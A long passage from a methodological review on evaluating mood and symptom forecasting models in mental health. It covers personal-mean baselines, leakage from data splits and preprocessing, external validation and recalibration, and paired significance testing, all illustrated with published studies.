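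DeMasi and colleagues also recommend reporting how the lifts are distributed. The average lift can be positive even if the model makes forecasts worse for many patients, and a service needs to know how many.

Their personal baselines had a small advantage because the team calculated them from all of a participant's days, including the day being predicted, while the models predicted each day from the others. For someone with 30 days of data, leaving out the predicted day raises the RMSE of the mean by 1/29, or 3.4%, which would turn 0.75 into 0.78 and 1.10 into 1.14. The deficits in the last three rows of the table are about this size. The rating models were therefore probably about as accurate as a properly calculated personal mean, which is still no reason to use them.

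The samples were also small, and the participants were not patients. DeMasi and colleagues point out that people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would make the personal mean a weaker forecast.

### How often studies reported a personal baseline

DeMasi and colleagues also reviewed studies published since 2010 that used sensor data to predict people's repeated ratings of their own mood or stress. Only about 23% reported a personal baseline. The paper's discussion describes the other 77% as comparing their models with a population baseline, but its figures show that only about half of all the studies reported one, so at least a quarter must have reported neither. Where studies gave enough information to calculate user lift, it was usually small and sometimes negative.

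Of the studies in the review, only the experiment by Asselbergs and colleagues had used a rank test to check for improvement across individuals. Its phone-based models predicted students' daily mood less accurately than each student's mean or a regression on the previous two days did. Asselbergs and colleagues had set out to repeat a study by LiKamWa and colleagues, whose models had placed 93% of mood ratings within a set margin of error.

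Asselbergs and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it fell within 0.5 points of the actual rating. On a five-point scale of how pleasant students felt, their phone-based models were correct 76% of the time, compared with 85% for each student's own mean. On a ten-point mood scale, the phone-based models were correct 55% to 57% of the time, the mean 62% and the two-day regression 64%. The mean and the two-day regression had almost the same squared error, 0.41 and 0.40, so recent moods added little to a student's average.

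The team also checked whether the phone-based models needed more data. They retrained them each day from the end of the first week to the end of the sixth, each time predicting the next day's mood. The models improved slightly but mostly remained less accurate than the mean. LiKamWa and colleagues had 60 days of data, and their models beat simple benchmarks, so a longer study might have narrowed the gap further. Asselbergs and colleagues doubted that many people would rate their mood for 60 days without being paid.

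Personal baselines still seem to be uncommon. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) write in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* that researchers compare models with these baselines "only rarely". The paper gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether the 23% from 2017 has risen.

*Machine Learning-based Context Aware EMAs* (King, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) does not compare its forecasts with each person's own average. The study predicted positive feelings in 73 people caring for a spouse or relative with dementia and in 45 healthy volunteers. Its neural network had an R² of 0.48 for the caregivers and 0.27 for the volunteers, while linear regression had a negative R² for both groups. The baseline was a random draw from a distribution with the mean and spread of the training scores. Such a draw has about twice the expected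 squared error of the mean itself, so this baseline is even easier to beat than the population mean.

### Recent studies that did compare with the personal mean

Passive sensing means recording behaviour through a phone or watch without asking the person anything. Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, tested it on 242 outpatients in Berlin with depression, anxiety disorders or related conditions, the kind of people missing from the 2017 analysis. For two weeks, the patients rated eight negative feelings up to eight times a day, while a watch and phone recorded their heart rate, steps, activity and location. The researchers trained the models on the first 80% of each patient's answers and used them to predict the rest.

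The personal mean had an R² of 0.51, so about half of the variance was between patients. This is well below the 0.8 in the invented example, which fits the suggestion that patients' moods vary more. But the sensors captured almost none of that extra variation. The best model, a random forest with a separate starting level for each patient, had an R² of 0.52, and its squared error was less than 2% below the personal mean's.

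In this study, models that used sensor and context data but did not identify the patient had an R² of about 0.01. Personalized models reached 0.52, and nearly all of that improvement came from knowing each patient's average. Without the personal mean for comparison, readers could easily have credited the improvement to personalized machine learning.

In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in another way. They collected daily ratings and phone data from 24 students for up to a year. A model that received only a label identifying the student could learn little beyond each student's average, yet it was about as accurate as one that also received 21 measures of behaviour.

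Zhu and colleagues tested a transformer, a type of neural network, on 133 adults, and it did slightly better. For negative feelings, rated from 1 to 7, its mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the personal mean, a statistically significant improvement. It did not significantly improve on the personal mean for positive feelings. The transformer also used people's earlier ratings, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much the phone data contributed.

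| Study | Ratings predicted | R² of personal mean | R² of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammelrath and colleagues | Negative feelings | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Phanord and colleagues | Five ratings of mood and stress | 0.17 to 0.50 (identity label only) | 0.18 to 0.49 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Negative feelings | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Positive feelings | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Fitting a separate model to each person does not solve the problem if researchers then pool everyone's forecasts to calculate R². When Phanord and colleagues did this, their individual models had R² values from 0.22 to 0.54, but models that used no behavioural data and gave each student a constant forecast had values from 0.16 to 0.50. Pooling includes the differences between students in the total variance, so even a constant forecast for each student can explain some of it. When the team calculated R² separately within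 each student's test data, it was −0.16 to −0.06 for the individual models and −0.08 to −0.04 for the constant forecasts. On this measure, adding phone behaviour made the forecasts slightly worse.

Choosing the best model after seeing the results can also hide how rarely models beat the mean. Langener, Bringmann and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context*, predicted the mood of 11 students from phone data, reports of social interactions and questionnaires about their friends and family. They tried different combinations of inputs, time windows and amounts of training data. When they chose the best version for each student after seeing the results, the models beat the student's recent mean for 9 of 11 students on positive feelings and 10 of 11 on negative ones. Across all versions, the share that beat the recent mean and had a positive R² was between 3% and 22%,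 depending on the inputs and the outcome. Even the chosen versions had an average R² of only 0.06. A service has to choose its model before it sees the results, so the lower success rates are closer to what it could expect.

### When a single earlier score does most of the work

Some studies measure symptoms only twice, so the only personal history is the score at entry. In *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues predicted whether 95 adults' depression scores would rise, fall or stay the same over two weeks. The participants were volunteers from the general population and received no treatment as part of the study. Their model used phone data, age, sex and the entry score, and was right 67% of the time when the researchers kept the test data out of every training step. Without the entry score, accuracy fell to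 47%. Always predicting "no change" would also have been right 47% of the time, because 45 of the 95 participants had unchanged scores.

For anxiety, removing the entry score reduced accuracy from 68% to 53%, compared with 49% for always predicting no change. An entry score can predict change for trivial reasons. Most of these volunteers had very low scores, and someone who starts at zero can't improve. Unusually high scores also tend to fall at the next measurement, partly because chance helped make them high. Comparing the full model with one that used only age, sex and the entry score would show directly what the phone data added.

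### Evidence that some patients' changes are predictable

The most favourable results come from Schreynemackers and colleagues, who followed patients with recurrent depression for up to a year and had enough data to analyse eleven of them. Each evening, patients rated two core symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 20. The team trained separate models for each patient on at least 60 days of phone and watch data, then predicted symptoms over the following weeks. Linear models predicted better than the patient's own average from the training period for 8 of the 11 patients. Random forests also beat that average for 8 patients, but not the same 8.

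Most of the gains were small. The linear models reduced the MAE by 1.23 and 0.76 points for two patients, but by no more than 0.22 points for the other six. The researchers had planned to examine only models with an R² of at least 0.30 and an MAE below 1 point. No patient's model met both conditions, so the researchers replaced these conditions with a test of whether the model beat the mean.

The largest gain may also have come from something other than the sensors. That patient's training mean predicted symptoms in the test periods very badly, which suggests that the usual level of symptoms had shifted. The models could use the month and the time since the study began, which can help them follow a slow change. An average of the last week of training answers would also follow some of that change. Adding this average as a baseline would help show how much of the gain came from the phone and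 watch, because a personal mean based on all past answers can become too easy to beat over a year.

Even so, the study gives a reason to look at each patient's lift and not only the average. If a model helps some patients and not others, a service could use it only for those it helps, provided the service can identify them from earlier data.

### When the population mean is the right baseline

The personal mean is the wrong comparison when the task is to identify which people are ill. Screening is meant to detect differences between people, and there are usually no earlier answers from each person to average. DeMasi and colleagues left such studies out of their review because each person is a single data point. The same is true when predicting the outcome of a course of online therapy.

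In the example with variances of 4 and 1, suppose a model could estimate a new patient's usual mood from phone data alone. Its R² could approach the personal mean's 0.8 without the patient answering any questions. That would be valuable, and the population mean would be a fair baseline for it. A regression on easily collected facts such as age and sex would be a harder baseline to beat.

The test then has to use people whose data were not used in training. Otherwise, a model may use people's habits to identify them and predict their average mood. For the behaviour-only model that Phanord and colleagues tested, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.38 when the same students appeared in both training and test data, but from −0.11 to 0.01 when the test students were not in the training data.

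Hammelrath and colleagues saw the same thing with fixed facts about patients, such as age, medication and type of phone. Adding these to a random forest raised its R² from 0.01 to 0.18 for patients in the training data, but the same model had an R² of −0.13 for 24 new patients. In a sample of this size, a combination of such facts can nearly identify a patient, so the model may have learned to recognize individual patients instead of learning how age or medication relates to mood. Without these facts, the sensor models were only marginally more accurate for new patients than the population mean, with an MAE of about 0.866 against 0.874.

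*Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026) reports a more encouraging test on new people. Models trained on data from 195 people with depression predicted the answers of 50 others better than chance for 12 of 15 questions. This is evidence that the sensor data carry some information about people outside the training data. But beating chance does not show whether the models can detect when a person feels worse or only identify which people generally feel worse.

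A therapist who can phone three of 40 patients today would want to know who is usually in the worst state as well as who has become worse. If the patients already answer daily questions, though, the service can rank them by their own averages without any sensors. A model is useful for choosing whom to phone only if its ranking is better than the ranking by averages.

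## Holding out data so that the test matches the intended use

A held-out test is informative only if the held-out data differ from the training data in the same way that future data will. An app that forecasts tomorrow's mood for people who have used it for months needs a different test from one that must work in a new user's first week. Researchers commonly split data in five ways.

| Held-out data | What the test measures |
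|---|---|
| Random answers from every patient | How well the model fills gaps between known answers |
| Later days of the same patients | Forecasts for patients who already use the service |
| All the answers of some patients | Forecasts for new patients from the same period |
| Patients who started later | Forecasts for the patients the service will treat next |
| Patients of another clinic or trial | Whether the model works elsewhere |

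### Why random rows leak

Leakage means that information from the held-out data reaches the model before the test. It is almost unavoidable when researchers treat each day of each patient's data as a separate row and hold out rows at random. If they hold out 20% of days, there is a 64% chance that the days before and after a held-out day are both in the training data, and a 96% chance that at least one is.

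Because moods persist, the answers on neighbouring days help predict a given day's answer. If successive answers have a correlation of r = 0.8, the AR(1) forecast from yesterday's answer has a squared error of 0.36, as in the earlier table. The best estimate from both yesterday's and tomorrow's answers has a squared error of (1 − r²)/(1 + r²), or 0.22. A random split can therefore make the error look 39% lower than any forecast could achieve in use, when tomorrow's answer is not yet available.

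A model can exploit the similarity between nearby days only if its inputs show which training days are close to the held-out one. The date or a slow-moving measure, such as average sleep over the past week, is enough. A random forest or neural network can use such inputs to reproduce the answers from nearby days, while a regression with a few coefficients mostly can't. Holding out random rows therefore favours flexible models over simple baselines.

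Random splits also don't test the hardest part of the task, which is forecasting the first bad day from the good days before it, as a service needs to do. If a patient's mood drops from 7 to 3 for ten days, a random split leaves most of those days in the training data, and the rest are easy to fill in.

### Later days, new patients and later patients

Rolling-origin evaluation imitates a service that forecasts for its existing patients:

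1. Choose a date, and fit the model and the baselines to everything before it.
2. Forecast the next day or week and record the errors.
3. Move the date past the days just forecast, refit everything, and repeat until the data run out.

Fechtelpeter and colleagues tested their models this way, one day at a time. The test should refit the model as often as the planned service will. Some outcomes also require a gap between the training examples and the test period. If the outcome is average mood over the next seven days, training examples from the last seven days before the cut-off include answers from the test period, so researchers have to drop them.

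Testing a model on new patients means holding out every answer from some people. The results can be much worse. The behaviour-only model that Phanord and colleagues tested lost all its accuracy on students who were not in the training data. The data must be split by person, not by course of treatment, because some patients return for more treatment. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* (Van Mens, Lokkerbol and colleagues, 2023) used Dutch clinic data in which 355 of 6,452 treatment records were not from unique patients.

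A service can only use a model on patients who arrive after it was built, but holding out patients at random mixes early and late ones. Holding out the latest patients, as Kravchenko and colleagues did for ICBT, also tests whether the model still predicts well after the service changes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that increasingly overestimated the risk of death after heart surgery in Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a team that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

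The same paper cites a rule of thumb that such a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome, so a clinic where 30% of treatments fail would need about 330 to 670 later patients.

### Leaks that happen before the split

Even a well-chosen split fails if researchers process the whole data set before splitting it, because information from the test data can leak into training. Most of these leaks make the model look more accurate than it is, and they are hard to find in a published paper because they depend on the order of steps in the code.

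Smoothing, for example, can leak test data into the training set. A centred three-day average replaces the answer on day 10 with the mean of days 9, 10 and 11, so if the training data end on day 10, their last value contains part of the first test answer. Smoothing the test answers inflates the result more, because it makes even unrelated answers correlate. If the original answers are independent, three-day averaging produces a correlation of 2/3 between neighbouring days, and an autoregression would have an R² of (2/3)², or 0.44, even though the original answers are unpredictable. Averaging only over earlier answers and testing on the original ones avoids both problems.

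Centring means subtracting each patient's mean. Suppose a patient averages 5 over ten training days and 3 over ten test days. Subtracting the overall mean of 4 leaves the training answers averaging +1, so the test answers must average −1. To keep that information out of training, the mean has to come from the training days alone. Rescaling by the lowest and highest possible scores is safe, since those limits don't depend on the data.

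Imputation, or filling in missing values, leaks information when the filled-in value depends on test data. Drawing a straight line between the answers before and after a gap does this if the gap spans the cut-off, but carrying the last answer forward does not. In data with one row per patient, the usual mistake is to fill gaps with an average over all patients, including those in the test set. Richter, Emden and colleagues avoided this in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* (2025) by using the median of the training patients, recalculated for every split.

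Selecting variables before splitting the data can make a model look accurate even when none of its predictors is related to the outcome. Among 200 unrelated predictors, about ten will correlate with the outcome beyond ±0.2 by chance in a sample of 100 patients. If researchers pick those ten using all 100 patients before splitting the sample, the chance correlations are present in the test patients too.

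Tuning causes a milder version of the same problem when researchers try many settings and report the error of the best one on the data they used to choose it. Nested cross-validation prevents this. An inner loop splits the training data again to choose the settings, and an outer loop measures error on patients whose data were not used to choose them. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) used ten folds in each loop and did all scaling and imputation inside the inner training sets.

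Including test days in a patient's personal mean gives the baseline an unfair advantage over the model. The advantage is slight in the analysis by DeMasi and colleagues but much larger when the test covers a long later period. If a patient's scores average 6 in training and 4 in an equally long test period, the mean of the training days alone is too high for the test period by 2 points on average. The mean of all the days is 5, which is too high by only 1.

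### One set of models, two tests

*Forecasting Mood in Bipolar Disorder From Smartphone Self-assessments* (Busk, Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues, 2020) tested the same models with two ways of splitting the data, which were 15,975 daily self-assessments from 84 patients with bipolar disorder in a Danish trial. Patients rated their mood from −3 (depressed) to 3 (manic), and about 90% of the ratings were between −0.75 and 0.75. The models forecast the next day's mood from the previous four days of answers about mood, sleep, anxiety, alcohol and other matters.

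The main model was a hierarchical regression. It estimates separate coefficients for each patient but pulls them towards the average for all patients, more strongly when a patient has provided little data. Pooled ridge regression uses one set of coefficients for everyone, and separate ridge regression fits a model for each patient using only that patient's data.

In the existing-patient test, the team divided each patient's record into 24 weeks and forecast each week after training on all patients' earlier weeks. In the new-patient test, the team trained the models on one patient's first two weeks and the other patients' complete records, then forecast that one patient's next 22 weeks. The team repeated this for 58 patients.

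| Forecast | Existing patients: R² | RMSE | New patients: R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean | −0.007 | 0.465 | −0.009 | 0.419 |
| Personal mean | 0.213 | 0.412 | −0.443 | 0.502 |
| Last value | 0.342 | 0.376 | 0.151 | 0.385 |
| Separate ridge | 0.345 | 0.375 | −0.471 | 0.506 |
| Pooled ridge | 0.450 | 0.344 | 0.340 | 0.339 |
| Hierarchical | 0.511 | 0.324 | 0.347 | 0.337 |

(The paper's text gives 0.547 as the hierarchical model's R² for new patients, but the RMSE of 0.337 fits the 0.347 in its table.)

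The hierarchical model's squared error was 11% lower than that of pooled ridge for existing patients, but only about 1% lower for new patients. Two weeks of data give little evidence of how a new patient differs from the others, so the hierarchical model's forecasts stay close to the pooled ones. A service that mostly sees new patients could use pooled ridge, which is simpler, and lose almost no accuracy.

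The personal mean went from clearly better than the population mean to clearly worse. If successive days correlate at 0.8, fourteen days of answers give about as much information about a patient's average as two independent answers, and estimating the average from them adds about 45% to the squared error of later forecasts. Fourteen independent answers would add only about 7%. A patient who joins during a bad fortnight gets forecasts that are too low for months.

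The task was even harder for separate ridge regression, which had to estimate 48 coefficients (twelve predictors on each of four days). Two weeks of data contain at most ten days with four earlier days to predict from.

The last-value baseline's R² fell by more than half in the new-patient test, although its RMSE hardly changed. That test covered different people and weeks, and mood varied less in it. If mood had varied as much as in the existing-patient test, an RMSE of 0.385 would have given an R² of about 0.31 instead of 0.15. Comparing R² between the two tests therefore exaggerates how much worse the baseline did on new patients.

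The new-patient test was also harder than real use, because the coefficients and personal means stayed fixed for 22 weeks. A service could refit them as answers came in, and at some point the hierarchical model would probably predict more accurately than pooled ridge. Plotting each model's error by week since the patient joined would show when that happens.

Busk and colleagues may have leaked test data into their model in two ways. They chose the four-day window because it had the lowest error in the existing-patient test, and then reported that error. They also centred sleep on each patient's mean without saying whether the mean excluded test days. Neither is likely to have changed the ranking, because they compared only seven windows and sleep contributed little to the forecasts.

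### What happens at another clinic

Testing a model on data from elsewhere is still uncommon. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier reviews in which only 20% and 30% of psychiatric prediction studies had done so.

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known failure. The study used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients who had a symptom score after four weeks. A penalized regression used 217 variables recorded before treatment to predict whether each patient's symptoms would be in remission.

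| Test data | Mean balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The training patients | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Another trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| One trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The trials used the same symptom scale and similar protocols, so ordinary clinics would probably differ more than these trials did. Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations: the patients differed too much between trials, the trials did not record the right information, or outcomes depend heavily on local circumstances. The table also shows that overfitting reduced accuracy more than changing trials did. Accuracy fell by 0.12 on held-out patients from the same trial and by another 0.06 on patients from a different trial. Even the 0.60 may be slightly high, because the team chose the best of 400 settings using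 the same held-out patients.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, attribute the poor performance to the number of predictors. They drew training and test patients at random from 18 trials, so differences between trials could not explain a poor result. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received a drug or placebo), the same type of regression had a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 columns of random numbers reduced it to 0.54, the same as Chekroud and colleagues had found across trials. Adding 104 such columns to a random forest reduced its balanced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.53.

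With 33 predictors and more patients, a combination of five models reached 0.63 on held-out patients and 0.68 on three further trials. When the team left out one trial at a time, accuracy for 16 of the 18 was within the range expected from random splits. This is good evidence that too many predictors can cause such a failure, though it doesn't rule out that differences between trials also contribute. Hieronymus and colleagues call their own accuracy far from clinically useful. They also warn that the models may mainly have identified patients who were already close to the remission cut-off before treatment. A regression on the pre-treatment score would test that directly.

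The review by Burghoorn and colleagues covers 28 studies, published up to late 2021, that tested models of treatment outcome on outside data. Average discrimination, measured mostly by AUC, was 0.72, but the 95% prediction interval ran from 0.46 to 0.89. A clinic that adopts such a model could get predictions anywhere from no better than chance to very good. The average is probably too high, because the reviewers took the best model for each outcome. The number of predictors made no difference across studies. This is compatible with the experiment with random columns, because studies with more predictors may also have had more patients or better data.

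Some models transfer to other organizations. Van Mens and colleagues trained a separate model at each of three Dutch organizations to predict which patients would not improve, and tested each model at the other two. The AUC was 0.77 to 0.80 both where the models were trained and at the other organizations. The lack of any drop is impressive because the figures for the training organizations came from resampling the training data, which should have made them too high. However, the conditions were favourable for transfer. All three organizations offered the same kind of short treatment and used the same questionnaire, and the models relied mainly on how much symptoms had changed early in treatment. The study also excluded 26,912 records, about 80% of the total, because questionnaires were missing.

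Coutts and colleagues trained models on each of two trials, one of established schizophrenia and one of first-episode psychosis, and tested them on the other. Balanced accuracy for remission fell from 69% to 63.5% in one direction and rose from 62% to 66% in the other. In the other trial, predicted and actual symptom scores after three months correlated at 0.40 and 0.58, but the correlations for percentage change in symptoms were only 0.20 and 0.14. People with severe symptoms before treatment tend to have worse scores after it in any trial, so a model can transfer by using initial severity without predicting who will improve most.

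The same caution applies to the model by Richter and colleagues, which used five facts about a patient, including neuroticism and childhood emotional abuse. The model was trained on 366 inpatients in Münster, and its predictions of current depression correlated with actual scores at 0.48 to 0.73 in nine other samples. For depression after treatment, the correlations were 0.20 to 0.54. The model did not use the pre-treatment depression score, which a clinic would have and which might predict the outcome just as well.

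### Updating a model with local data

A clinic that gets poor results from an outside model can often repair it. The simplest repair, called recalibration, changes the predicted risks without changing the order of patients. Suppose 30% of treatments failed where the model was built and 50% fail at the new clinic. The odds of failure are 0.43 and 1, so the clinic multiplies each patient's predicted odds by about 2.3. A predicted risk of 20% becomes 37%. (Fitting the correction to the clinic's own data would give a slightly different factor.)

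Recalibration cannot help a model that ranks patients badly. For such a model, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), a systematic review, recommends re-estimating some or all of the coefficients before trying to build a new model, because updating usually requires estimating fewer numbers. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023) adds that researchers should measure the original model's performance at the new site before changing anything, so that they can tell whether an update is necessary.

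There is some evidence that updating a model with local data helps. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (2026) tested a model that predicts nursing-home residents' ability to carry out daily activities. The model performed worse in a new population, but adapting it with local data restored much of its ability to rank residents, and more local data generally helped. This is less certain for mental-health treatment, because response to therapy may be harder to predict than physical ability.

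*Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* (2023) points out that an updated model needs to be tested again on patients whose data were not used in the update. A clinic with several hundred completed treatments can also fit its own regression on a few symptom scores. An imported model is worth using only if, after updating, it predicts better than that regression.

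## Measuring the gain over the baselines and testing whether it is real

A clinic that compares an imported model with its own regression will almost always find some difference in error, because no two methods predict exactly alike. Before acting on the difference, the clinic has to find out whether the model with the lower error would also be more accurate on other patients, and by how much.

### One error per patient, compared in pairs

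The comparison starts with one error for each patient and method, averaged over all of that patient's held-out answers. Subtracting the model's error from the baseline's gives one difference per patient. DeMasi and colleagues called this difference user lift when the baseline is the personal mean, but the subtraction works with any baseline. Here are six invented patients:

| Patient | Baseline's error | Model's error | Difference |
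|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| E | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| F | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.046 points, so the standard error of their average is 0.046/√6, or 0.019. Dividing the average by its standard error gives a t value of 3.2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.012 to 0.108. Treating the two columns as errors from different patients would give a standard error of 0.176, more than nine times as large, and the gain could not be distinguished from chance. Some patients are much easier to predict than others with either method, and pairing removes that variation.

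The interval has to account for the grouping of answers by patient. Suppose 50 patients give 100 answers each, and the differences in error within a patient have a correlation of only 0.1. The variance of the average is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be for 5,000 independent answers, so an interval that ignores the grouping is less than a third as wide as it should be.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which deals with tests of language models that contain groups of related questions, gives a standard error that allows for grouping. In terms of patients and answers, it is:

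SE = √(SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE₀ is the usual standard error, n is the total number of answers, s is the score on one answer (here the difference in error) and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different answers from the same patient, counted in both orders. If a patient's scores are all alike, that patient counts as a single observation. If scores from the same patient are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the usual standard error holds. Averaging within each patient first has nearly the same effect, and it stops patients who answer often from dominating the result.

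When a few patients have extreme differences, a t-test can mislead. Zhu and colleagues used two alternatives. In a bootstrap, they drew 133 participants at random with replacement, kept all of each one's test answers, recalculated the gain, and repeated this 2,000 times. They took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. They also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sign of each participant's difference and its rank by size. They counted a gain as significant only if both tests agreed.

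### Correcting for several comparisons

If a team compares a model with six equally accurate methods, testing each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction controls this risk by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's method also controls it but is less strict. It multiplies the smallest of six p-values by six, the next smallest by five and so on, then raises any corrected value that is below the previous one to equal it.

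A team can avoid most of the correction for multiple comparisons by naming its main comparison in advance. If it uses the tuning data to choose the strongest baseline, it needs only one test, against that baseline, and can report the other comparisons descriptively.

Zhu and colleagues compared five approaches with the personal mean for two outcomes and did not correct for these ten comparisons. Their transformer's gain for negative feelings would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which would raise its p-values from 0.001 and 0.004 to 0.01 and 0.04. But the original p-values are too small, because the team chose the best of twelve versions of that model by its error on the test data.

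### Deciding whether the gain is large enough

The skill score is the gain divided by the baseline's error. For the six invented patients, it is 1 − 0.84/0.90, or 6.7%. Calculating it from the average errors is safer than averaging each patient's own score, because a patient who almost always gives the same answer has a baseline error near zero, which can produce an extreme percentage. Readers also need to know which error the score uses, because a model whose errors are all 5% smaller than the baseline's has a skill score of 5% on absolute error but almost 10% on squared error.

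One of the six patients would have been better off with the baseline. Validation studies should report the share of such patients, but estimates of it are uncertain when each patient has little test data. Zhu and colleagues tested on only four answers per participant, far too few to tell who benefits.

A large enough study can make even a trivial gain statistically significant. In the same study, a neural network that used only earlier ratings beat the personal mean for positive feelings on both tests, but by 0.002 points on a seven-point scale, which no patient would notice. The gain was also too small for a patient to notice with the best model that Hammelrath and colleagues tested, which had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.596, compared with 0.600 for the personal mean (a skill score of 0.7%).

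A service should therefore set the smallest worthwhile gain before it sees the results. It can do this by rerunning past data and counting how many decisions a given reduction in error would change. If an app offers support whenever forecast mood is below 3, a gain that changes one decision in 500 hardly justifies asking patients to wear a watch. The service can tell whether the measured gain is large enough if its confidence interval lies wholly above or wholly below the smallest worthwhile gain. If the interval includes that value, the service needs more patients.

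### Seven ways of forecasting well-being

Fechtelpeter and colleagues followed much of this procedure in their benchmark. They tuned the models on the 46 participants in sample 1 and tested them on the 48 in sample 2 and the 51 in sample 3. They retrained the models each night on all the data up to the first questionnaire of the test day, and forecast the rest of that day. Testing started on day 11 and included only days on which the participant had completed the first questionnaire and at least two others.

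For each participant, the team averaged the absolute errors over the 15 items, then over the day's questionnaires, then over all test days. They compared each method with the recurrent network using a paired t-test and multiplied the p-values by six. The table also gives the error on answers that came directly after an exercise.

| Forecast | Sample 2: MAE | After an exercise | Corrected p | Sample 3: MAE | After an exercise | Corrected p |
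|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.228 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.075 |
| Personal mean | 0.917 | 0.895 | <0.001 | 0.847 | 0.861 | <0.001 |
| Linear regression (exercises only) | 0.950 | 0.976 | <0.001 | 0.877 | 0.938 | <0.001 |
| VAR(1) | 0.976 | 1.031 | <0.001 | 0.894 | 0.928 | <0.001 |
| Kalman filter | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.002 | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.172 |
| Recurrent network (PLRNN) | 0.831 | 0.838 | – | 0.795 | 0.814 | – |
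| Transformer | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.401 | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.050 |

The recurrent network had the lowest error in both samples, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the baseline. If VAR(1) had been the only baseline, readers would have seen error reductions of 15% and 11%, both highly significant. But VAR(1) and the regression were less accurate than the last value and the personal mean in both samples, so a method can be more accurate than either of them and still be no better than repeating the patient's latest answer.

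The next table gives the network's skill score against each alternative and an estimate of the share of participants for whom the alternative had the lower error. The paper does not report this share, so the estimate is based on its t values and assumes that the differences between participants are roughly normal.

| Compared with | Skill score, sample 2 | Made worse, sample 2 | Skill score, sample 3 | Made worse, sample 3 |
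|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 4.7% | 38% | 7.6% | 36% |
| Personal mean | 9.4% | 20% | 6.1% | 18% |
| Linear regression | 12.5% | 11% | 9.4% | 12% |
| VAR(1) | 14.9% | 24% | 11.1% | 22% |
| Kalman filter | 8.7% | 28% | 10.3% | 37% |
| Transformer | 3.5% | 39% | 2.9% | 35% |

More than a third of participants would probably have had better forecasts from their last answer than from the network. Averaging over 15 items may also hide differences between items. The network's error for tiredness was about twice its error for resilience, so a service interested in one symptom would want to see the network compared with the last answer on that item alone.

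### Is the lead over the last value real?

In sample 2, the network's average lead over the last value was 0.041 points, with a t value of 2.14. Dividing the lead by the t value gives a standard error of 0.019 and a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.080. In sample 3, the lead was 0.065 points, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.115. Both intervals exclude zero, but they are not adjusted for the six comparisons. Neither result is significant after a Bonferroni correction. Holm's method gives corrected p-values of about 0.08 in sample 2 and 0.025 in sample 3, so only the sample 3 result would count as significant.

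A non-significant result is weak evidence that two methods are equally accurate, especially in samples this small. The t values imply that the participants' differences had standard deviations of about 0.13 and 0.18 points. An 80% chance of detecting an average gain requires roughly 8 × (standard deviation / gain)² patients. For a gain of 0.04 points, that is about 85 to 160 patients, even with a single planned comparison.

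Combining the two samples gives a clearer result. Weighting each sample by its precision gives an average lead of 0.050 points, with an interval from 0.020 to 0.080. The p-value is about 0.001, which is still significant after multiplying by six. The team had tuned the models on other people, so both samples are fair tests. The network is probably more accurate than the last value on average, but the advantage is small, equivalent to being one point closer on one rating in 20.

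It is less clear that the network would beat the best simple forecast. The last value and the personal mean had similar errors, and the benchmark did not include an AR(1) for each item, which combines the two. In the stationary model behind the earlier tables, errors this similar over a day of prompts imply that successive answers correlate at about 0.8. If errors are also roughly normal, an AR(1) with the right parameters would have an MAE about 18% below the personal mean's in sample 2 and 14% below in sample 3. The network's MAE was only 9% and 6% below the personal mean's.

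Real answers are less regular than that model, and estimating its parameters from a few weeks of data reduces accuracy. VAR(1) and the Kalman filter also use earlier answers, and their poor results suggest that the real gain could be much smaller. Still, an AR(1) could plausibly have removed the network's whole lead, and running it would take little computation.

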